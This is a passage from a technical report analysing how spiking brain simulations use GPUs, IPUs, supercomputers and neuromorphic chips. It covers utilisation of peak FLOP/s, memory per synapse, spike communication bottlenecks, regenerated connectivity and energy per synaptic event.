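|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | 1,545 | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 5.6 s | 0.09% |
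| V100 | 1,530 | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 6.4 s | 0.07% |
| A100 | 1,410 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 7.3 s | 0.05% |
| RTX 4090 | 2,520 | 8.3 × 10¹³ | 3.9 s | 0.02% |

The A100, a data-centre GPU, has a 45% higher peak than the 2080 Ti, a consumer card, but took 30% longer to run the simulation. The 4090 has about six times the 2080 Ti's peak but was only 1.45 times as fast. With random spikes as input, the A100 and the 2080 Ti took almost exactly the same time.

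Clock speed predicts the cards' order in this table better than peak does. That would make sense if the simulation spends most of its time on short tasks that must run in sequence, since a faster clock shortens each task and extra cores don't. Four cards are too few to establish this, and the order changes slightly with random input.

Comparing results from different years can make speed appear to grow with peak. GeNN's real-time factor fell from 1.84 on a V100 in 2018 to 0.272 on a 4090 in 2023, a 6.8-fold gain in speed, while the peak rose 5.3-fold, but GeNN also changed between the two runs. When Golosio and colleagues ran one version of NEST GPU on both cards, the 4090 was only 1.65 times as fast.

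### Four IPUs and eight

An IPU keeps all its data in fast memory next to its cores, so slow main memory can't explain low utilisation there. According to Graphcore's *Product description*, the machine with four IPUs has a peak of 3.49 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for 32-bit numbers. At 22.7 times real time, PD14 needs

7.1 × 10⁹ × 22.7 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, or about 0.05% of peak

Measured against the higher peak that Graphcore advertises for 16-bit work, the share is about 0.01%.

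The IPUs do more arithmetic than this count includes. Schöfmann and colleagues' program keeps 16 partial copies of each neuron's input so that different cores can add weights without interfering. Summing the copies takes 15 additions per neuron at every step, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ extra FLOPs per simulated second, which is more than all the arithmetic the model itself requires. Including these additions would raise utilisation to about 0.12%, but figures for dense networks leave out comparable overheads too.

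PD14 needs at least four IPUs. Using eight doubled the peak to about 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and halved the number of neurons and synapses each core had to handle, but the simulation slowed from 22.7 to 15.6 times real time, and utilisation fell to about 0.016%. Schöfmann and colleagues tried several ways of dividing the neurons among the cores, and 15.6 was the best result, so a poor division probably doesn't explain the slowdown.

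On four IPUs, one step took about 4.4 microseconds, or 8,000 clock cycles, in which the cores had to complete all four phases of the simulation cycle. On eight IPUs, a step took longer, about 6.4 microseconds, because spreading the network over more IPUs added more communication time than it saved in computation.

This result is the clearest evidence that a machine's peak FLOP/s doesn't determine how fast it runs a spiking simulation. The machine with twice the peak was slower, even though both machines used the same chips and ran the same program and benchmark.

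Adding hardware sped up other systems, but by much less than it raised their peak performance. The table gives results for a network of fixed size as hardware is added. Al Hafiz and Podobas used a half-size version of PD14 for both their comparisons, one on FPGAs and one on the supercomputer Dardel.

| System | Hardware | Real-time factor | Gain in speed | Energy per event (nJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
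| NEST, 2018 | 3 → 12 nodes | 4.58 → 2.47 | 1.86× | 5,800 → 9,900 |
| NEST, 2022 | 1 → 2 nodes | 0.67 → 0.53 | 1.26× | 330 → 480 |
| Dardel, half-size | 1 → 2 nodes | 0.43 → 0.36 | 1.19× | 275 → 428 |
| NeuroRing, half-size | 1 → 2 FPGAs | 0.73 → 0.51 | 1.43× | 49 → 84 |
| IPU, 2026 | 4 → 8 chips | 0.044 → 0.064 | 0.69× | – |

Even the 1.43-fold gain on FPGAs probably overstates the benefit of the second chip, because the two-chip design also ran at a higher clock speed, 268 megahertz instead of 204. If simulation speed is proportional to clock speed, the second chip contributed only about 9%.

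In every row with energy figures, the larger machine also used more energy per event. The machine that uses the least energy for a simulation is therefore smaller than the one that runs it fastest.

### How much of this is due to PD14's size?

PD14 is arguably too small for modern hardware. The RTX 4090 simulates fewer than five neurons per core, and a chip with so little work will have low utilisation however the program is written. Senk and colleagues say the model is too small to benefit from large numbers of GPUs.

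By a rough calculation, a larger network might reach about 30 times PD14's share of a GPU's peak, which would still leave about 99% of the arithmetic capacity idle. At a real-time factor of 0.272, each step of the PD14 run takes 27 microseconds, and kernel launches take at least 10 of those microseconds by the earlier estimate. Removing that delay would raise utilisation only from 0.03% to 0.05%, but a larger network could also keep more of the cores busy. Memory traffic would still limit it to about 1% of an H100's ordinary peak, the figure calculated earlier for a complete simulation of simple neurons.

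*Fast simulations of highly-connected spiking cortical models using GPUs* (2020) describes a network of a million neurons with 1,000 connections each. On an RTX 2080 Ti, one simulated second took about 70 seconds, whereas PD14 took about one. The larger network had 13 times as many neurons and 3 times as many synapses, but its neurons also followed more complicated equations, so we can't tell how much of the extra time came from size.

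The eight-IPU result may not hold for other models. Schöfmann and colleagues expect that models with more work per neuron, or with activity concentrated in particular regions, would benefit more from extra chips. A larger network might well run faster on eight IPUs than on four. The result shows that we can't predict from the FLOP/s of extra chips whether they will help, not that they are useless for brain simulation.

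### Learning and simplified connections

The synaptic weights in PD14 never change. A simulation with learning would have to update them as it ran, which adds arithmetic and requires writing synapse data as well as reading it. Senk and colleagues expect such simulations to take longer than the results so far suggest. Learning unfolds over hours or days, so it is also one of the main reasons for wanting high speeds. At 22.7 times real-time speed, a day of activity takes about an hour to simulate.

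Some systems avoid storing the connections. The IBM INC-3000 simulation regenerates each connection from a random seed whenever a spike has to travel along it (Heittmann, Psychou and colleagues, 2022, *Simulating the Cortical Microcircuit Significantly Faster Than Real Time*). This reproduces PD14's connection statistics but can't copy a particular brain. The IPU simulation stores every synapse, so its speed is more relevant to emulation.

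Other systems run a smaller version of PD14. BrainScaleS, a chip that represents neurons with analogue circuits, runs one about 10,000 times faster than real time and uses less than 12 nJ per event. But it has room for only 43 million synapses, about a seventh of the number in the full model, so its result isn't directly comparable with those in the table.

### Energy compared with the brain

Senk and colleagues cite estimates that a brain uses 19 to 760 femtojoules (millionths of a nanojoule) per synaptic event. At 13 nJ, the IPUs use 17,000 to 690,000 times as much. The Agilex chip's logic uses an estimated 9 nJ, which is 12,000 to 470,000 times as much as the brain. Senk and colleagues describe the remaining gap as five to six orders of magnitude, but their figures give about four to six.

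The brain's range is wide partly because nobody knows how many synaptic events occur in it each second. A human brain uses about 20 watts, which would power 2.6 × 10¹³ events per second at 760 femtojoules per event, or about 10¹⁵ at 19 femtojoules. Both rates fall within the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events per second that underlies Carlsmith's estimate.

The energy a machine uses per event also depends on how many events it processes per second, because much of its power consumption continues when few spikes arrive. Al Hafiz and Podobas measured 49 nJ per event for the half-size circuit on a single FPGA. The same type of chip used about 110 nJ per event when running a small spiking network that solved Sudoku puzzles. It drew less power on that network but processed far fewer events per second.

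## What limits a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain?

A simulation on this scale needs thousands of chips mainly to have enough memory, and it runs slowly largely because the chips must exchange spikes. The Digital Twin Brain, which has 86 billion simple neurons, ran on 14,012 GPUs, although six of them running at peak speed could have done its useful arithmetic in the same time.

### The Digital Twin Brain

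*Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a model built from scans that divide the brain into cubes 3 millimetres wide. One type of scan measures how much tissue each cube contains, which sets its number of neurons. Another measures how strongly nerve fibres link it to other cubes, and the program draws individual connections at random to match those strengths. Neurons in the cortex and the regions beneath it receive 1,000 synapses each, and those in the brainstem and cerebellum receive 100. The total is 47.8 trillion synapses, between a twentieth and a half of the number in a real brain.

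The simulation uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with four kinds of synaptic input. The program updates the neurons and exchanges their spikes once per simulated millisecond. The cluster had 224 terabytes of GPU memory and a theoretical peak of 126 petaFLOP/s (1.26 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s).

By a rough count from the model's equations, updating one neuron takes about 35 FLOPs, most of them for the four kinds of input. At an average of 7 spikes per second, one simulated second therefore needs

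neuron updates: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons × 1,000 steps × 35 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs

synaptic events: 4.78 × 10¹³ synapses × 7 ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs

The table combines this count with the running times that Lu and colleagues measured.

| Average firing rate | Time per simulated second | FLOPs per simulated second | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 per second | 65 s | 3.3 × 10¹⁵ | 0.04% |
| 15 per second | 78.8 s | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 0.04% |
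| 30 per second | 118.8 s | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ | 0.03% |

These shares are close to the 0.03% that the cortical microcircuit reached on a single graphics card, although this network has about a million times as many neurons. Even at 100 FLOPs per update, the share in the first row would be only 0.11%.

Lu and colleagues also measured a GPU's speed in each phase. It ran at about 150 billion FLOP/s (1.7% of its peak) while calculating synaptic currents, and at 2 to 5 billion FLOP/s (at most 0.05% of peak) while adding up incoming spikes. They attribute this to scattered spikes, which prevent the GPU from reading neighbouring memory addresses together.

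If those rates are right, updating the neurons took about 2 of the 65 seconds and delivering spikes took perhaps 10 to 20. Most of the rest was probably spent sending spikes, copying them between processors and waiting for the slowest GPU. That would also explain why the running time less than doubled when the firing rate more than quadrupled.

### Less than five bytes per synapse

Lu and colleagues say that GPU memory determined how many neurons they could simulate. Dividing the memory by the number of synapses shows how tight it was:

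224 × 10¹² bytes / 47.8 × 10¹² synapses ≈ 4.7 bytes, or 37.5 bits

This is less than the paper's description of the data seems to require. For each synapse, the program stores which GPU holds the source neuron, which neuron it is on that GPU, the type of synapse and the weight. Identifying one of 14,012 GPUs takes 14 bits. Each GPU holds about 6.1 million neurons, so identifying one of them takes another 23 bits. (The paper gives 61.3 million per GPU, which looks like a misplaced decimal point.) Two more bits for the type bring the total to 39, which is already too many without the weight.

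The program may avoid some of this by grouping synapses by source GPU, so it doesn't have to repeat the GPU's number. That would leave about 12 bits for the weight and everything else. Or it may not store every synapse. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, say that the simulator from Lu's group doesn't store information about individual synapses, which conflicts with the tables Lu and colleagues describe.

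In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, a commentary on a later paper about the same simulation, Wang and Aimone (2024) note that it had roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses and ran on hardware with roughly a tenth of the FLOP/s of an exascale machine (one that can do 10¹⁸ FLOP/s). They infer that today's largest computers are about big enough to model every synapse. This is plausible, but the FLOP/s figure is weak evidence for it, because the simulation left more than 99.9% of that capacity idle. Memory is better evidence, since the supercomputer El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, or 5.4 bytes for each of 10¹⁵ synapses, which is slightly more per synapse than the Digital Twin Brain had.

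### Other very large runs

The table compares the Digital Twin Brain with five other runs. The figures for the K computer, a Japanese supercomputer, come from Lu and colleagues' survey of earlier work. The last column divides the machine's memory by the number of synapses, so it shows the memory available per synapse, not the amount the program used.

| Machine and year | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Seconds per simulated second | Bytes available per synapse |
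|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K computer, 2014 | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | Point neurons | 2,482 | 120 |
| K computer, 2019 | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | Point neurons | 322 | 41 |
| Digital Twin Brain, 2023 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point neurons | 65 to 119 | 4.7 |
| Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments each | 32 | – |
| Leonardo, 2025 | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | Point neurons | – | 25 |
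| LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point neurons | – | 27 to 106 |

The speeds are hard to compare because both K computer runs used steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and so did ten times as many steps per simulated second as the Digital Twin Brain. The 2014 study identified the bandwidth between nodes as a key bottleneck.

The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku, the K computer's successor, used its computing power to model each neuron in detail. Neulite's *Publication* page calls the neuron model perisomatic, which means that the ion channels are concentrated around the cell body. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, a project leader, told GeekWire that each neuron is a tree of hundreds of interacting compartments. The simulation ran at an estimated 7.3 petaFLOP/s, less than 2% of the 442 petaFLOP/s Fugaku can reach. This comes to about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per neuron per simulated second,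 several hundred thousand times as many as in the Digital Twin Brain.

Each node holds only about 60 neurons, so memory capacity can't have determined the size of this machine. Arkhipov says that a macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku, but the simulation might not run at a useful speed. If the running time grew in proportion to the number of neurons, one simulated second would take about six hours. Arkhipov also says that making such models realistic will take far more experimental data.

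In a 2025 paper, Golosio and colleagues tested NEST GPU on up to 1,024 Nvidia A100 GPUs of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. They found that peak memory use depends largely on the number of connections on each GPU, and that the exchange of spikes between nodes is the main bottleneck for speed. To estimate whether larger networks would fit in memory, they had four processes each build their share of a network as though thousands of other processes existed, without simulating the neurons' activity.

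Based on these tests, Golosio and colleagues expect that JUPITER, a new exascale computer in Germany, could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as a human cortex. The largest network they ran had about 1% as many neurons, but Futurism reported the projection as something the team had already demonstrated.

Li (2026), in *A Unified Intermediate Representation and Execution Architecture*, reports another capacity test, of 860 million neurons and 860 billion connections on 30 computers. It covered only 100 milliseconds of simulated time, and Li presents it as evidence of how large a network the program can hold, not how fast it runs.

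In 2026, a Chinese team simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulation sustained 24.4 petaFLOP/s on 18,432 nodes. Each node has a peak of 120.6 teraFLOP/s, so the simulation reached about 1.1% of their combined peak. That is much higher than the Digital Twin Brain's 0.04%, though the reported figure may include operations that the rough count above leaves out. The computation took about 2,900 seconds, but the paper doesn't give the biological time simulated, so we can't calculate how much slower than real time it ran.

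The whole-brain model needed at least 4,608 nodes because of its memory use. Quadrupling that number made it nearly four times faster, but the much smaller PD14 slowed down when Schöfmann and colleagues doubled the number of chips.

### Lists that grow with the whole brain

Adding machines only partly reduces the memory needed on each one, because the index that a process uses to look up a neuron's synapses commonly has one entry for every neuron in the network, including those with no synapses on that process. With 86 billion neurons and 8 bytes per entry, the index would take 688 gigabytes. A LineShine node has 576 gigabytes of memory and runs 16 processes, each of which would need its own index.

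Feng and colleagues therefore keep entries only for neurons that have a target on the process. In a test on 144 nodes, this cut total memory use by 35%. Most pairs of brain regions have few or no direct connections, so a process that holds one small region can leave out entries for most of the brain's neurons. A network with completely random connections would benefit less.

### Small messages on fast links

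In the LineShine simulation, a spike may have to reach thousands of processes, and the average message between them was 357 bytes. Links between computers approach their full bandwidth only with messages of about 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, so sending each small message separately would use about 4% of that bandwidth. The Digital Twin Brain sent spikes between nodes at 0.8 gigabytes per second over links rated at 25 gigabytes per second, or about 3% of their capacity.

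Feng and colleagues' solution uses the time spikes take to travel through a brain, which in their model averages 76 time steps and is at most 354. The program sends urgent spikes immediately. It bundles the others with messages going in the same direction, passes the bundles from process to process, and holds any spike that arrives early until it is due. The whole simulation ran 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as it did with standard communication routines, with no change to the neurons, the synapses or the machine's peak FLOP/s.

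The uneven structure of real brains makes communication harder. In the Digital Twin Brain, the most connected cubes had up to 35 times as many outgoing connections as the least connected ones. Lu and colleagues compared this realistic version with an artificial brain that had the same number of neurons and synapses per neuron, but in which each cube connected only to two neighbours. The artificial brain ran much faster. Two networks can therefore have the same operation count but need very different amounts of communication.

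### Arithmetic has improved faster than memory

Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the bottlenecks in mammalian-scale simulation partly to uneven improvements in hardware. The table shows the growth rates they report and the total growth each would produce over ten years.

| Resource | Growth every two years | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s | 3× | about 240× |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6× | about 10× |
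| Interconnect bandwidth | 1.4× | about 5× |

Memory capacity has also lagged behind arithmetic speed. Japan's Earth Simulator had 41 teraFLOP/s and 10 terabytes of memory in 2004. El Capitan has about 42,400 times the FLOP/s but only 540 times the memory, so the ratio of memory to peak arithmetic speed fell from 0.24 to 0.003 bytes per FLOP/s.

A brain simulation needs much more memory relative to its arithmetic than El Capitan offers. Running the Digital Twin Brain in real time would take about 3.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 7 bytes per synapse, as in Schöfmann and colleagues' simulator, its connections would fill about 330 terabytes, or 0.1 bytes per FLOP/s. The Earth Simulator had a more suitable ratio of memory to arithmetic, but it was far too small. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the simulation would need ten times as much arithmetic, which would lower the ratio to about 0.01 bytes per FLOP/s,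 still three times El Capitan's.

Forecasts that extend the growth of peak FLOP/s may therefore be too optimistic about when emulation becomes affordable. If memory bandwidth were the limit and these trends continued, a simulation would run about 10 times faster after ten years, while peak FLOP/s would grow about 240 times.

Better software could make up some of the difference. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute part of the interconnect problem to programs that update every neuron and synapse on a fixed clock, and they note that few GPU frameworks support event-driven simulation. They add that engineers have spent a decade learning to spread AI training over many chips, whereas most neuroscientists still use one GPU or a small cluster. The gains on LineShine suggest there is still a lot to improve.

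### Regenerating connections instead of storing them

If a rule generates the connections, a program can save most of the memory by recalculating them when they are needed. Computers make "random" numbers with a formula that always gives the same sequence from the same starting number, called a seed. When neuron 512 fires, for example, the program combines the number 512 with a seed for the whole network and generates a sequence from the result. It uses the sequence to choose the target neurons, weights and delays, delivers the spike and then discards this list of connections. When neuron 512 fires again, the same calculation produces the same list.

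Izhikevich's large brain simulation regenerated its synaptic connections as needed instead of storing them. Storing the weights would have taken 10,000 terabytes, about 45 times the GPU memory of the Digital Twin Brain's cluster. James Knight and Thomas Nowotny developed a GPU version of this method, called procedural connectivity, which lets GeNN run networks of millions of neurons on a single GPU.

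We can estimate the saving for a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses that each receive 1 spike per second. We assume that regenerating a synapse takes 50 operations, a made-up but reasonable number.

| | Stored connections | Regenerated connections |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second for synapses | 10¹⁴ | about 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Memory for connections, at 7 bytes each | 700 terabytes | almost none |
| H100s needed to hold the connections | 8,750 | 0 |
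| H100s needed for the operations, at 10% of ordinary peak | 15 | about 760 |

The neurons' input buffers would take roughly another 260 H100s in both cases, if they were the same size as PD14's. Regeneration therefore increases the operation count about fiftyfold and shrinks the machine to roughly a tenth of its size. A forecaster who compared only the operation counts would conclude that the second program needed the bigger computer. (Many of the extra operations would be on whole numbers, so a strict FLOP count would miss them.)

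Feng and colleagues measured a similar saving in their 144-node test, where regeneration reduced memory use to 21.8% of the original with a negligible effect on running time. Regeneration also used the processors' matrix circuits, which can generate random numbers very quickly by multiplying whole numbers. Across all of LineShine, these circuits could in theory do 1.7 × 10¹⁸ whole-number operations per second, about 70 times the FLOP/s that the brain simulation sustained.

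### Why this doesn't work for a particular brain

Regenerating connections from a seed can't reproduce the measured connections of a particular brain, because almost certainly no seed will generate them. 64-bit seeds can produce at most 2⁶⁴ different networks. Even ten neurons have 90 possible one-way connections, each present or absent, which makes 2⁹⁰ possible wiring diagrams. Most of those diagrams therefore have no seed that generates them.

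Real brains have regularities that a program could use to compress the connection data. For example, nearby neurons are more likely to connect, and each type of cell tends to connect to certain targets. But these regularities only narrow the set of possible targets. If they left each neuron with 100,000 possible targets, of which it connects to 1,000, recording which 1,000 would still take about 8 bits per synapse. That is about 100 terabytes for 10¹⁴ synapses, and storing 8-bit weights would double it.

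Learning adds a further problem, because the original rule no longer gives the right weight once a synapse has changed. The program could store only the changes, but after enough learning it would be storing a number for most synapses. If synapses also appear and disappear, it would have to record new targets. Feng and colleagues use regeneration only for synapses that never change, and their brain model has no learning. Golosio and colleagues list as future work both loading a measured set of connections and adding or removing synapses during a run on many GPUs.

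A simulation that doesn't have to copy a specific person's brain could use a random network with the right statistics, which might avoid these requirements. Such a network can be useful for studying epilepsy or brain rhythms, but it has never learned anything, and a person's memories and skills presumably depend on which connections they have and how strong those connections are. To do what a particular adult can do, the simulation would need either that person's connections or a long period of learning, and in both cases it would have to store the connections and their strengths.

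## How far does hardware built for spikes help?

Neuromorphic chips, which are built for spiking networks, help most when few neurons fire. On Intel's Loihi 2, a simulated fruit-fly brain ran 82 times faster than on a conventional simulator when most of its neurons were silent, but only 2.4 times faster when every neuron fired 40 times per second. Each chip also stores few connections, so holding all the connections of a human brain would take at least several hundred thousand chips, compared with about 9,000 large GPUs.

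### Small memories and spike routers

A GPU keeps most of its data in separate memory chips and fetches it in blocks. Neuromorphic designs divide the memory into small pieces and put one beside each processor. *SpiNNaker2* (Gonzalez, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor to the SpiNNaker machine with 152 small cores per chip, each with 128 kilobytes of its own memory. A core sleeps until a message arrives, runs a short program and goes back to sleep. A spike travels as a small packet containing a 32-bit number that identifies the neuron that fired. Each chip has a router that looks up the number in a table and forwards the packet to all the cores that need it. Ordinary clusters have no such circuits, so their programmers work hard to bundle spikes into longer messages.

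This arrangement changes the balance between arithmetic and memory. Intel reports that Hala Point, a machine with 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, has a combined memory bandwidth of 16 petabytes per second and can process 380 trillion synapses per second. That allows 42 bytes for each synapse, while spike delivery on the IPU moves about 15 bytes. An H100 can move only 0.05 bytes in the time its ordinary circuits take to do one FLOP.

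Even on these chips, spikes trigger only part of the work. On SpiNNaker 2, an arriving spike triggers the synapse calculations, but each core still updates its neurons at regular intervals, as an ordinary simulator does.

SpiNNaker 2 gives up the least flexibility, because its cores run ordinary programs and researchers can write any neuron model for them. But this flexibility reduces its capacity. *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) reports that the first SpiNNaker could simulate fewer neurons as their models became more complex, and that its memory was organised much like a conventional computer's. SpiNNaker 2 has the same problem with large networks. According to *Language Modeling on a SpiNNaker 2 Neuromorphic Chip* (2023), each chip has 19 megabytes of memory beside its cores and 2 gigabytes in a separate memory chip. A network too large for the 19 megabytes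 has to fetch synapses from the separate chip, much as a GPU fetches data from external memory.

Loihi 2 has more specialised cores, which run short neuron programs with fixed-point numbers. The time step, weights and number of connections all have to fit within the limits of the circuits. IBM's older TrueNorth chip had even tighter limits, with at most 256 inputs per neuron.

### Neurons made of analogue circuits

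BrainScaleS represents each neuron with an electrical circuit whose voltage stands for the neuron's voltage. The circuit charges, leaks and fires about 10,000 times faster than a biological neuron. Because BrainScaleS doesn't calculate this voltage, it has no time steps and no neuron-update FLOPs to count.

The drawback is that every neuron and synapse needs its own piece of silicon. Schöfmann and colleagues note that on BrainScaleS-2, a neuron circuit has 256 synapses and a chip has 131,072. A neuron in the cortical microcircuit benchmark (PD14) has 3,880 synapses, so it would need 16 circuits joined together. A chip could then hold 32 such neurons, and the whole benchmark would take over 2,000 chips.

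The circuit also fixes much of the model. To run a reduced PD14 on the older BrainScaleS-1, researchers had to replace the benchmark's synapses with the type the hardware had, whose effect depends on the receiving neuron's voltage. High speed makes delays harder to reproduce too. At 10,000 times the speed, PD14's shortest delay shrinks from 0.1 milliseconds to 10 nanoseconds, and the spike has to reach its target in that time.

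### A fruit fly's brain on twelve chips

Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, simulated a fruit fly brain from its measured wiring diagram, which is closer to emulation than PD14's random connections. The brain has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They merged synapses that joined the same two neurons, which left about 15 million connections, and used simple leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The weights never changed, and every connection had the same delay.

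The average neuron had about 100 incoming connections, but one had 10,356. Storing every connection separately took 20 chips, but some neurons still had too many inputs to fit in a core's 128 kilobytes of synaptic memory. Wang and colleagues had to limit each of these neurons to 4,096 inputs.

They then avoided the cuts by letting connections share stored entries. If 1,000 neurons connect to neuron 40, all with a weight of 1, the core can store one entry, "add 1 to neuron 40", and all 1,000 senders can point to it. Rounding the weights to 9 bits made many of them equal, and the largest number of entries for any neuron fell from 10,356 to 165. The whole network then fitted on 12 chips. This layout creates more traffic, because a neuron has to send a separate message for each connection, where the first layout needed only one per receiving core. With learning, each of the 1,000 weights could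 change and would need its own entry again.

The rounding had small effects. It clipped the 1,091 strongest weights, and some neurons fired more often than in the reference simulation. Others fired less because of a simplification in how the input reached them. When Wang and colleagues put the same approximations into a conventional simulator, it reproduced both differences.

The speed test stimulated about 20 neurons that detect sugar. Only about 0.3% of the brain's neurons responded, and the average firing rate across the whole network was 0.1 spikes per second. Further tests made all the neurons fire at random at a chosen rate. The baseline was Brian 2, a popular simulator for ordinary processors.

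| Average firing rate | Brian 2, time per simulated second | Loihi 2, 0.1 ms steps | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per second (sugar test) | 4.4 s | 0.054 s | 82× |
| 1 per second | 10.1 s | 0.28 s | 37× |
| 10 per second | 11.5 s | 1.7 s | 6.6× |
| 40 per second | 14.0 s | 5.8 s | 2.4× |

With steps of 1 millisecond, Loihi 2 was 356 times faster than Brian 2 in the sugar test, but it had only a tenth as many steps to compute. Brian 2's running time hardly depends on activity, whereas Loihi 2's grows almost in proportion to it, so Loihi 2's advantage comes mostly from neurons that aren't spiking. A brain whose neurons average 1 spike per second or less would benefit, though Wang and colleagues suggest that very active regions might run better on conventional hardware.

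The fly-brain study didn't compare Loihi 2 with a GPU, which would probably have been a harder test. An RTX 4090 simulates a second of PD14 in 0.27 seconds. That second involves about 60% more synaptic events than a second of the fly's brain at 40 spikes per second, but about half as many neuron updates. A GPU might therefore run the busiest fly test several times faster than the 12 Loihi 2 chips did. In the sugar test, Loihi 2 would probably still be faster, because the time spent launching GeNN's four kernels at every step would alone add up to at least 0.1 seconds.

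### What a "synaptic operation" counts

Makers of neuromorphic hardware advertise synaptic operations per second, which aren't equivalent to FLOP/s. In one synaptic operation, the chip looks up a stored weight and adds it to the target neuron's input. The addition usually involves small whole numbers, such as the 8-bit values in the rating for Intel's Hala Point, so strictly it isn't a FLOP. But the operation also includes finding the weight and the target, which takes a GPU far longer than the addition. Neuron updates are counted separately, and Intel's announcement on Business Wire gives a rating of 240 trillion neuron operations per second. Each of these may involve many arithmetic steps.

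The choice of conversion changes the comparison by a factor of more than 4,000. If each synaptic operation counts as 1 FLOP, Hala Point's 3.8 × 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second are less than 40% of the peak of a single H100's matrix units. If we instead count 15 bytes moved for each spike delivered, matching that rate would take about 1,700 H100s.

Like peak FLOP/s, the rating can be very far from what a real network achieves. At 40 spikes per second, the fly's brain involves 6 × 10⁸ synaptic events per simulated second, which took 5.8 seconds:

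6 × 10⁸ / 5.8 ≈ 10⁸ events per second

Hala Point's rating works out to 4 × 10¹² operations per second for twelve chips, and the simulation reached about 0.003% of that. PD14 reaches a higher share of peak FLOP/s on an RTX 4090. The low share on the twelve chips is probably partly due to the layout, which saves memory by sending more messages. The very uneven connections may also have left most cores waiting for the busiest ones.

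The same goes for energy. Hala Point uses at most 2,600 watts, or 0.007 nanojoules per synaptic operation at its rated speed. If each chip in the fly simulation drew as much power as a Hala Point chip does at maximum, the simulation used about 260 nanojoules per event.

Flaherty's *Intel breaks a billion neurons for world's largest neuromorphic computing system* gives Hala Point a third rating, 20 quadrillion operations per second, which is about 50 times the synaptic rate. This figure may be so high because it includes operations that a dense network would perform but the chip skips. A chart of operations per second could therefore show values for this machine that differ fiftyfold, depending on which rating it uses.

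### The largest machines

Hala Point is rated at 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, which is only 111 synapses per neuron. At PD14's 3,880 synapses per neuron, it could support only 33 million neurons, less than half the number in a mouse brain.

Even Hala Point's capacity of 128 billion synapses depends on how many bits each one takes. Its 140,544 cores have 128 kilobytes of synaptic memory each, or about 18 gigabytes in total, which is just over one bit per synapse. The capacity figure presumably assumes one-bit weights or many connections that share a weight. Hala Point's speed rating is for 8-bit synapses, and 128 billion separate 8-bit weights would need about seven times the memory it has.

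Intel claims that Hala Point can run its full 1.15 billion neurons 20 times faster than a human brain. The same announcement, reprinted in Industry USA's *Intel Builds World's Largest Neuromorphic System to Enable More Sustainable AI*, says the machine is "not intended for neuroscience modeling". The fly simulation put about 11,500 neurons on each of 12 chips in a smaller, 32-chip Loihi 2 system, while Hala Point's rated capacity works out to a million neurons per chip.

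Sandia National Laboratories' *Advancing neuromorphic computing at the Neural Exploration and Research Lab* describes Hala Point and a second machine at the same site, which has 1,152 SpiNNaker 2 chips and is rated at 175 million neurons, or 1,000 per core. At 7 bytes per synapse, the memory beside the cores would hold about 18 synapses per neuron, so any realistic network would have to keep its synapses in the external memory, which has room for about 1,900 per neuron. Sandia's first projects on this machine have been numerical calculations, such as using random walks to work out how heat flows through an object.

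*Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) gives the full SpiNNaker 2 design as 70,000 chips and 10 million cores. Gonzalez and colleagues report that the manufacturer had made more than 35,000 chips, for a machine with about 5 million cores. In China, Zhejiang University and Zhejiang Lab unveiled the Darwin Monkey machine in 2025. Pereira (2025), in *China Builds World's Largest Neuromorphic Supercomputer*, describes it as simulating billions of neurons on about as much power as a household uses. Neuron counts like these are of little use for judging emulation without the number of synapses, the firing rate and the running time.

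### A 478-fold speed-up on a different task

In July 2026, news reports presented a chip from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences as a faster rival to Nvidia's GPUs. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'*, reports that the team put the chip's speed at 50 to 478 times that of an A100. The title of the original paper in *Science*, "A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors", makes no comparison with GPUs.

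The chip was tested on reconstructing the folded surface of the cortex as a three-dimensional mesh, which could help surgeons find their way during an operation. It doesn't simulate a brain's neurons. The reconstruction method combines an artificial neural network with a differential equation, which the computer has to solve in many small steps.

According to Guangming Daily's *首款神经动力学芯片问世 有助于脑机接口等技术发展* (2026), the neurodynamics chip stores the network's weights as electrical conductances in its memory cells and multiplies by them inside the memory array. These conductances drift predictably, and the designers use the drift to do some of the repeated calculations that digital circuits would normally handle. One step takes 2.12 milliseconds. The chip therefore avoids moving weights, as neuromorphic designs try to, but it speeds up matrix multiplication, the main operation of dense networks.

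Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) reports a speed-up of up to 478 times over the A100 GPU. Compared with other chips specialised for this kind of calculation, the chip was 4 to 36 times faster and used 12 to 25 times less power. The article doesn't specify what software the GPU ran or how many problems it worked on at once, and a GPU working on one small problem can be almost idle.

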